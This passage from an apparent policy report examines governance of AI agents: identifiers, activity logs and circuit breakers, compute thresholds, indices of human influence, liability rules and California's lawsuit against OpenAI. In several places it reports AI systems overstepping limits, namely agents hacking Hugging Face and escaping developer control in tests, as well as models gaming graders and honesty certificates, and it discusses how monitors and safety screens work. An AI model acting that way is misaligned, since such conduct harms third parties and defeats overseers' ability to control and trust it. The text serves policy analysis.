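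In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents averaged only about ten messages or files a day each, so a limit on each agent's messages would have had to be very strict to stop them. A limit on the group's total traffic would have had a better chance, as would an alarm that went off when agents that should be working alone contacted one another. The stock market's circuit breaker likewise depends on an index of many shares.

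*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which could serve as building blocks for such limits. Stock markets already have something similar to each of these.

| Proposal for agents | What it would do | Counterpart in US stock markets |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifier** | Link an agent to someone who can stop it | Codes that show which broker sent an order |
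| **Activity log** | Let investigators reconstruct events | A combined record of orders and trades, which regulators required after the flash crash |
| **Rate limit** | Slow a runaway process until people can look at it | Limits on how far a share's price can move within minutes |
| **Incident report** | Warn others who run similar systems | Exchanges' duty to tell regulators about system failures |

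Incident reports would be more useful if everyone described incidents in the same terms. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear events, which lets people in different countries understand one another's reports without discussing definitions during an emergency.

The US body responsible for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, it asked the public how to secure AI agents against threats such as hijacking. In February, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support standards written by industry, encourage open protocols, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity. A NIST paper from the same month considers how existing standards for logins and permissions could show which agent took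 an action and on whose authority. NIST has no power to require any of this, so its work will matter most where companies already want a common standard, as in the first game.

Identifiers in particular depend on wide adoption. An agent without one can operate freely unless websites, banks and other agents refuse to deal with it, and a website that refused alone would lose business to those that did not. Even if everyone adopts them, identifiers pose a privacy risk, because a complete log of what a person's agents do is a fairly complete record of that person's life. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway includes surveillance among the harms that weaken a society, so a standard for logs must also specify who may read them and for how long.

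A circuit breaker for agents would also need a number to watch. Markets have a public index, but nobody publishes one for the behaviour of agents across companies. OpenAI can quickly halt jobs on its own computers, but halting agents from a dozen companies would require the companies to agree in advance on what triggers a halt, who sends the signal, and when work may resume.

### Lines drawn in computing power

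Many rules for frontier models apply only above a certain amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

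That model would be above the EU's compute threshold but below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above $10^{26}$. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and because they spare small companies. But compute is only a proxy for danger, so the amount used to train a model may not reflect how dangerous it is.

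Training compute seems to be becoming a less reliable measure of capability. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount of compute used. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

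Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations to train in September 2025, when California's governor signed the law, would take only about $10^{25}$ by December 2026. To keep covering equally capable models, the state would have to lower its threshold about tenfold in those 15 months.

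Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore not be covered by rules that apply to each model above $10^{26}$ operations, such as California's requirement to publish a report before release. Their developers may still have some obligations, because the Californian law also places duties on any company that has trained one model above the threshold. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities justify it.

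Legislators could instead set the threshold by what a model can do, as developers' own frameworks try to. That requires measuring capability, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good measure for AI. One more point on an AI benchmark can represent a small improvement or a large one, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

Lewis's objection is more damaging to a speed limit, which requires inspectors to measure progress, than to a threshold. A threshold only requires them to decide whether a model has crossed it, for example by helping novices through the key steps of an attack more than an agreed percentage of the time. The test still has to resemble the real danger, and it costs far more than calculating training compute. A law could use compute to decide which developers must run the tests and the results to decide what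 they must do next, but the compute cutoff would have to be low enough to catch models like those Kaplan describes.

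## What could protect human influence while AI keeps spreading?

A compute threshold can determine which models a developer has to test, but it doesn't keep people in charge of the companies and governments that later use those models. Kulveit and colleagues propose four groups of measures to do that, though they concede that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

| | Main proposals | How they would help | Main cost |
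|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure human influence** | Track AI's share of output, of large corporate decisions and of popular culture | People could see a slow loss while they can still reverse it | Companies have to open their records |
| **Limit AI's influence** | Require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI can own, tax AI revenue | Institutions would go on needing people | Society gives up some of what AI could produce |
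| **Strengthen people's influence** | Faster democratic processes, laws people can understand, AI delegates, forecasting tools | People could keep up with faster institutions | More direct control could expose the state to harmful cultural change |
| **Align whole systems** | Research on how a society of people and AI can keep serving people | The other measures would have a clearer target | The results may come too late |

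### Who made the decision?

One proposed indicator is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, though deciding what to count is difficult. National statistics offices could collect it, since several already survey firms about AI and keep individual answers confidential.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a way to measure who makes the decisions in programming. A model read about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

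Claude's overall share of decisions therefore depends on the mix of planning and execution. In a session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, Claude would make about 1.5 of the planning decisions and 16 of the execution decisions, or 70% of the total. Its share of the planning decisions alone would be 30%.

A statistics office could count only decisions above a certain size, say 0.1% of a company's yearly revenue, or $10 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. If a high share of AI decisions brought taxes or extra rules, the company could split a $30 million purchase that AI had chosen into four orders of $7.5 million, and none would count. It could also have a manager approve the AI's choice and record the decision as the manager's, or have AI cut 200 takeover targets to three and leave the final vote to the board.

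Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call this last route *agenda control*. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, looks at *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle an outcome by agreeing. On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten decisive coalitions of three, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they take a third seat, people can no longer decide anything without an AI's vote, and the three AIs can settle any vote on their own. Counting the human board members would show a steady decline from five to two, but not when control changed hands.

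Executives' estimates are a poor substitute for records. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 executives and reports that chief executives think AI already makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and expect it to make 48% by 2030. These estimates cover only decisions that a company can reduce to consistent rules. Fortune (2025) reported on a mid-2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which just 6% said their companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes on their own. The two results are compatible because the questions were so different.

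### The first indices

AI developers have begun to publish figures about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screens every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research.

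One in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well or that the screen misses a lot. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many harmful actions got through. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check, but they might not be able to tell the public much. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

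*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes some measures that may be harder to manipulate, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. A company already records what it spends on staff and computers, and has other reasons to keep those accounts accurate.

For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: how much popular work people create, how much of the selection and distribution they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is. Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, which could hide a low score on one part. Suppose people in a country create nearly everything but algorithms choose what everyone sees, so it scores 0.9 for creation, 0.2 for selection, 0.8 for interaction and 0.7 for diversity. With equal weights, the index is 0.65. If the government gives creation a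 weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the index rises to 0.80.

All of these indicators could mislead because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who use AI a lot may be gaining control over their work instead of losing it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by searching 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged and came back for the next.

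Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who rates conversations may also have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether people are keeping their influence, and a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

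### When is a human signature a formality?

The simplest limit on AI is a rule that a person must approve its important decisions. The rule's effectiveness depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes, and experiments in medicine are discouraging.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 45.5% of the time. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received advice that contained errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for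 those who received sound advice. Errors are usually rarer in real work, which gives reviewers even less reason to stay alert.

Reviewers may also defer to an AI because it makes sense to do so. Suppose an AI answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer working alone answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 108 times, and the AI will be right in 99 of those. A reviewer who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would raise the number of errors from 10 to 100, so a reviewer who understands this would sensibly approve all of the AI's answers.

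Time also limits human review. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the billion agent actions that Anthropic screened in a month, the work would take more than 8 million hours, or a month's work for about 52,000 full-time staff. Many managers seem ready to skip the review. In *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, Dayanand reports a poll for the software company Dataiku in which 72% of 800 senior executives said they would approve agents' critical decisions even if they couldn't review the reasoning.

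A regulator can test whether human review works by planting cases that a reviewer ought to reject, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between about 10% and 30%, and the reviewer's approval is a weak safeguard. One commenter on the post warned that such tests mostly cover the failures people expect. The tests also miss the reasons an organisation might ignore a correct objection, such as fear of liability.

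Requiring human sign-off can protect people's influence even when it no longer improves accuracy. Soldiers who have to approve each strike can refuse to fire on a crowd, however good the targeting software is. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure, and checking that organisations keep enough expertise to take decisions back from AI. Requiring sign-off makes most sense for a small number of decisions where refusal matters, because reviewers could give each one proper attention. It also slows decisions, which is a serious drawback for an army whose enemy has no such rule.

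### Taxing AI revenue

A tax on AI-generated revenue could pay for incomes and subsidise human work in important jobs. If AI does a job for $5,000 a year and a person does it for $50,000, a $45,000 subsidy would make them cost the employer the same. People would keep the job, its skills and some ability to refuse.

The tax's biggest weakness is that companies can influence what counts as AI revenue. A law firm might earn $10 million from contracts drafted by AI and checked by lawyers. At a rate of 20%, it would owe $2 million if the revenue were attributed to the AI and nothing if it were attributed to the lawyers, so the firm will say that the lawyers did the work. A rule requiring human sign-off would help it make that claim, because every contract would carry a lawyer's signature. Taxing all company profits more heavily would avoid this dispute, but it would also remove the incentive to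 keep employing people. Either tax can leave citizens dependent on payments from the state.

### Why limits wear out

Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI's influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get round it. For example, a rule requiring human sign-off might cost a company $1 million a year in lost speed, while breaking it carries a 20% yearly chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million a year, so the company complies. If better AI doubles the cost of waiting for people every year, breaking the rule becomes profitable after a little over three years. Regulators would have to keep raising the fine or catching more violations to maintain compliance.

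A country that restricts AI on its own faces the same pressure, so lasting limits would need international agreement. Temporary limits can still be worth having if people use the time to build protections that do not become more expensive as AI improves.

### Delegates that bargain for people

Measures that strengthen people are meant to protect human influence while AI keeps spreading, because they use AI's progress instead of slowing it. An *AI delegate* would represent one person's interests. It could read a 2,000-page bill and explain how the bill would affect that person, respond to a public consultation, or negotiate rent. Forecasting tools could show voters the likely results of a policy before they chose it.

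An AI delegate can help a person bargain more skilfully, but it does much less to improve their bargaining position. If AI can do a worker's job for $5,000 a year, even a perfect negotiator cannot get an unsubsidised wage much above $5,000 from an employer who cares only about cost. Delegates would help most where people still have something others need but find it hard to act together. For example, delegates for ten thousand tenants could agree on a rent strike in an afternoon.

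Unequal agent quality is another problem. In Anthropic's trial market, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals as almost equally fair. Sharma and colleagues' finding about ratings suggests that people might also prefer an agent that takes over their choices. The state could reduce the inequality by providing everyone with equally good agents, but citizens would then be using agents supplied by the state to bargain with it.

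Better tools for influencing institutions may not be enough, since AI could be changing the culture that people's wishes come from. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep human values and agency. This is the least developed group of measures, and they accept that there is no compelling picture of what success would look like. Moon and Boudreaux do define an endpoint to avoid, in which one smallest coalition, whether a few people or a group of machines, decides every question.

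### Who pays when no one is uniquely responsible?

Liability can protect people without a regulator deciding in advance what AI may do. A victim normally has to show who caused the harm, but courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired at a quail and a pellet hit a companion in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove he hadn't fired it.

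Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. If three AI companies jointly cause $100 million of damage and two go bankrupt, the third pays everything. This protects victims and gives a solvent company a reason to check which automated firms it deals with, but it also makes careful companies pay for damage that careless ones cause.

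*Market-share liability* divides damages among companies according to their sales. California's Supreme Court introduced it in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years few women could identify which one had supplied their mothers. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each company paying in proportion to its market share.

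Market-share liability works less well for AI. DES was the same drug whoever made it, while one company's agents may be much safer than another's. The rule also weakens the incentive to be careful. For example, ten equal companies might each be able to prevent $100 million of harm by spending $20 million on precautions. If courts could trace the harm, every company would spend the money. Under market-share liability, a company that skips the precautions saves $20 million and pays only $10 million, a tenth of the harm it causes. If all ten skip them, each pays $100 million. The rule compensates the victims but recreates the collective action problem among the companies. Agent identifiers and logs would help by letting courts trace more of the harm to its source.

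Neither rule would do much about a production web. A company that replaces its managers with software commits no legal wrong, even if a thousand companies doing the same leave people without influence. Courts can act once wrongful conduct has caused a legally recognised injury, but by then it may be late.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Much more can be done when a single company is identifiable. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

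According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a million misled customers would cost them $5 billion. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

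The investigation also brought out information that no voluntary index would have shown. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to the state's investigators that there had been over 80.

The suit's other claim, *public nuisance*, covers interference with rights shared by a whole community, and it could apply to more than one company. California counties and cities used it against three former makers of lead paint, and the courts held the companies jointly liable for making old homes safe, without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But the case took almost two decades and depended on evidence that each company had promoted a product it knew was dangerous.

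OpenAI replied that California's suit seems to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If so, an order against OpenAI would not change the other labs' tests, and California would have to sue each of those labs or pass a law covering them all.

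## Which of these dangers do the responses leave uncovered?

California's suit may change how OpenAI tests its models, but it would do little about thousands of companies slowly handing their decisions to machines. Other responses have similar gaps. The table rates four of them against five dangers. "Strong" means the response, if it worked as intended, would break a step the danger depends on. "Partial" means it would delay or weaken a step, and "weak" means it would leave the main steps intact.

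| Danger | Pacing agreements | Tests of single models | Standards for interacting agents | Measures to protect influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drifting proxies** | Partial: more time to repair bad measures | Partial: can catch models that game their grader | Weak | Partial: people can still change the measure |
| **Production web** | Partial: delays machines that could do the remaining jobs | Weak | Partial: logs keep companies open to audit | Strong while limits last: companies still need people |
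| **Loss of influence** | Partial: slows the replacement of people | Weak | Weak | Strong while limits last: institutions still need people |
| **Accumulated harm with a shock** | Weak: AI already in use does much of the harm | Partial: can prevent some shocks | Partial: can stop a shock from spreading | Partial: people can still run services by hand |
| **Fast linked failures** | Weak: existing systems can already cause them | Partial: can find a flaw before many systems share it | Strong: can halt the whole group | Partial: a person must approve irreversible steps |

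These ratings are judgements. The table also understates the overall value of tests and pacing, because it leaves out the danger they mainly address, which is takeover by a single misaligned AI.

A fast linked failure depends on machines reacting to one another before people can step in. A halt that covers the whole group, like the stock market's circuit breakers, gives people time to do so. The production web and the loss of influence depend on institutions no longer needing people. Rules that reserve decisions or jobs for people preserve that need, but competition makes the rules harder to maintain. Activity logs would help against the production web because its companies are most dangerous once nobody can audit them. However, the protocols that let agents trade would help the web form.

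### Every model can pass

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and how it behaves. Every model in Critch's production web could pass such tests, because the tests would not measure whether company boards were supervising their AI less to keep up with rivals.

Testing models in groups is harder because there are so many possible groups. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before anyone varies the task or the owners' instructions. For risks of this kind, Chin recommends mapping which agents interact and using systems-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions, including those between parts that each work as designed.

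Tests of single models are still useful because many companies rely on the same few models. Finding a flaw before release can protect every company that uses the model, which makes a common-cause failure less likely. Tests can also catch a model that games its grader, but they cannot show whether a police force is using a well-behaved model to hide complaints.

### What do current rules count as a risk?

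Under most rules for frontier models, developers assess their own models, so the risks listed in a rule largely determine what developers look for.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of the main instruments. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the chapter, loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model", so the term would not cover losing control of an economy.

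Signatories must also consider a wider range of risks, including threats to democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power. The code lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination between AI systems as possible sources of risk. A developer could therefore identify gradual disempowerment as a risk, but the code does not require it to. The AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that people are losing influence to many ordinary models and that its own makes no special difference.

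The code's incident-reporting rules also fit slow harms badly. A developer has to give the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events and the model involved. Someone reporting a gradual loss of influence could hardly give any of these details.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judges that the code "stands to meaningfully improve current AI safety" if developers adopt it widely. Signatories must keep adding safeguards and reassessing a model until every risk they identify is acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

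California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A thousand separate incidents costing $5 million each would not qualify, even though they would do $5 billion of damage in total.

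The law can cover harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model contributed materially. The yearly review of the law's definitions does not have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI might not have had to report even the attack on Hugging Face under California's SB 53. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the duty would probably have depended on whether the damage exceeded $1 billion, or whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

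Developers' frameworks concentrate on a few dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, since revised, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covered only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it no longer tracked persuasion. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research.

Mengesha finds no explicit trigger in such frameworks for psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable users, or for agents that assist crime on a large scale. Chin notes that developers typically test for weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, a list that omits gradual loss of control.

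| Instrument | Does it cover gradual harm? | Does it cover harm from several systems? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | Only if a developer identifies it as a risk | Yes, as a possible source of risk |
| **California's SB 53** | No, the harm must come from one incident | Only if a frontier model contributed materially |
| **OpenAI's framework (April 2025)** | No specific threshold | No specific threshold |
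| **Anthropic's policy (2025)** | No specific threshold | No specific threshold |

### Pacing leaves existing AI in use

Recent pacing proposals concentrate on AI that does AI research. On 7 December 2026, a California legislator introduced a bill, SB 27, that would limit how much computing power developers use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that the bill could also lead to limits on capability itself. But slowing research would not stop an insurer from replacing its claims staff with a model already on sale. If UK firms kept adopting AI at their recent rate, the share using it would rise from about 35% to 53% during a two-year pause.

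Pacing would still delay the production web, because slower research would probably postpone the machines it needs for mining, building and repairs. A delay would also give people more time to fix bad measures. In Christiano's 2021 story, people run out of time to do this.

How much the delay helps depends on what people do with it. A two-year pause would have been too short to complete the EU's first AI standard, which took 41 months.

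### When a standard becomes a target

Companies can comply with a standard without becoming any safer. Suppose a rule halts any group of agents that sends more than 10,000 messages an hour. A company could divide one operation among five groups that each send 9,000. Every group would comply, but the operation would still produce 45,000 messages an hour.

AI models can also game standards. The model that Højmark and colleagues studied could have earned an honesty certificate just by knowing what the test rewarded.

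Standards can allow for some of this. Auditors can keep some tests secret and change them often. The EU's code asks developers to show that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real use. Regulators can also choose measures that no single company controls, such as an index covering many companies. A standard that companies partly game may still prevent some accidents, but it does harm if people trust the certificate and stop looking for problems themselves.

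### Rules for harms that nobody causes alone

Laws normally place duties on someone, but the harms Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility may have no primarily accountable party. Regulators can still assign responsibility in advance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes how, after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began scoring large banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, even if it has done nothing wrong.

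A similar rule could give an AI company extra duties once enough hospitals or power grids depended on it. The company might have to keep another supplier's system ready as a backup and help its customers practise working without AI. These duties would address the dependence that turns one flaw into a widespread failure.

But many smaller suppliers could create the same danger. If the threshold were 10% of hospitals, twelve suppliers with 8% each would serve 96% of hospitals without any of them reaching it. If their models shared a weakness, the hospitals could still fail together. The rule would therefore also have to count shared models and weaknesses.

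### Who shapes the rules?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulation to make the rules serve its own interests. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up some safety and liability provisions. According to the law, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry practice. Much of the law therefore requires them to continue what they were doing.

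Companies also have far more money and information than their regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Many regulators can't evaluate frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or on access developers grant voluntarily. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that developers write most of the disclosures California requires themselves and that no state law makes them accept an audit.

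Turning an industry practice into law still has some value, because a large developer can no longer quietly abandon its framework. SB 53 requires it to follow the framework it publishes and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law is not simply a way for large companies to burden small ones.

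Developers sometimes ask for stronger rules. After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Public pressure may have made it hard to keep opposing the law, or OpenAI may have wanted its rivals to face the same requirements. Either motive could still lead to a better law.

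Capture could also affect which dangers the law addresses. Developers already test their models, so mandatory tests cost them relatively little. Limits on what customers may delegate to AI would shrink their market, so developers have more reason to oppose these limits, even though they are the measures most likely to stop a production web.

Mengesha suggests limiting capture by having an independent panel with rotating members choose the emergencies that companies and agencies must plan for. The panel would also guard against officials who exaggerate threats to expand their powers.

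### Plans that assume prevention works

Mengesha mainly criticises developers' policies for assuming that prevention will succeed. The policies specify tests, safeguards and release conditions, but include little about how other organisations would respond if these measures failed. A developer, a cloud provider and a hospital might discuss their plans for the first time during an emergency.

Even very reliable safeguards can leave a large risk. Suppose they have a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous failure, independent of the others. If developers together face 100 such failures a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

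Mengesha accepts that prevention should come first and expects it to work most of the time. But preparing for failures benefits society as a whole, while each company bears the cost of its own preparation, so companies have little reason to prepare enough. Plans also have to work across organisations, because a developer that can halt its own agents still needs someone to restore the services that depended on them.

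None of the four responses in the coverage table mainly aims to prepare society for shocks, for example by practising manual operation and storing spare equipment. Such preparation could restore some resilience against many kinds of shock. This gap matters most for accumulated harm, where most of the risk comes from society's lost resilience.

Emergency plans are less useful against gradual disempowerment. They need an event to trigger them, and they depend on people still having the authority and skills to respond. People could slowly lose that authority and those skills before anyone declared an emergency.

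### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on international AI governance may not happen until there is a crisis. They describe the United States and China as competing for advantage, smaller powers as seeking access to AI, and international institutions as unable to enforce rules. A crisis could make inaction worse for countries than cooperation, but only briefly. They do not want a crisis, and call preparing for one a second-best approach.

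The size of a crisis does not determine how much governance it produces. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to reforms in the UK but little new international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and it also produced little lasting international governance. But the 2008 financial crisis led to new banking rules across most major economies.

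Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if:

- people can clearly see what the problem is
- the harm affects all major powers about equally
- it involves a field whose experts people already trust
- institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

The financial crisis met these conditions, but COVID-19 did not, because governments disputed its origins, expertise became political and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Climate change has also caused enormous concern without a proportionate response.

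A fast linked failure in finance might meet all four conditions. A production web would meet few of them, because it might have no clear beginning and could make some countries much richer than others. Accumulated harm would eventually produce an unmistakable shock, but by then years of disinformation might have destroyed the trust needed to respond. A gradual loss of influence might never produce a recognisable crisis, in which case the opportunity Wilkinson and colleagues hope for would never come.

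California's response to the attack on Hugging Face supports part of their argument and indicates that an incident can change politics without killing anyone. Within five months, OpenAI had asked for a stronger law, the governor had ordered officials to develop recommendations on embedded auditors and kill switches, and legislators had introduced new bills. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been far outside mainstream debate a year earlier.

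However, these proposals mostly target frontier developers and automated AI research, which have much more in common with the incident than a slow loss of influence does. The opportunity could also close, because a draft federal law would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Drafting agreements in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, could help people use an opportunity before it passes. Their example is an amendment to limit greenhouse gases called HFCs, whose text existed for years before countries adopted it in 2016. They also want governments to agree on "red lines" that activate emergency measures when crossed. Mengesha objects to waiting for such events because a serious AI failure could leave too little time to learn from it.

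Measurement sometimes makes a slow harm visible enough for governments to act. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 countries agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Those chemicals had relatively few producers and feasible substitutes, so replacing them was much easier than limiting AI throughout an economy would be.

Governments could still apply the idea to AI by setting warning levels in advance. They could require hospitals to restore manual backups if fewer than 80% of them passed a yearly test of working for a week without AI, and set similar levels for the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These levels would give people a specific reason to act even without a disaster, though a government that benefited from the change could ignore the warning or move the threshold.
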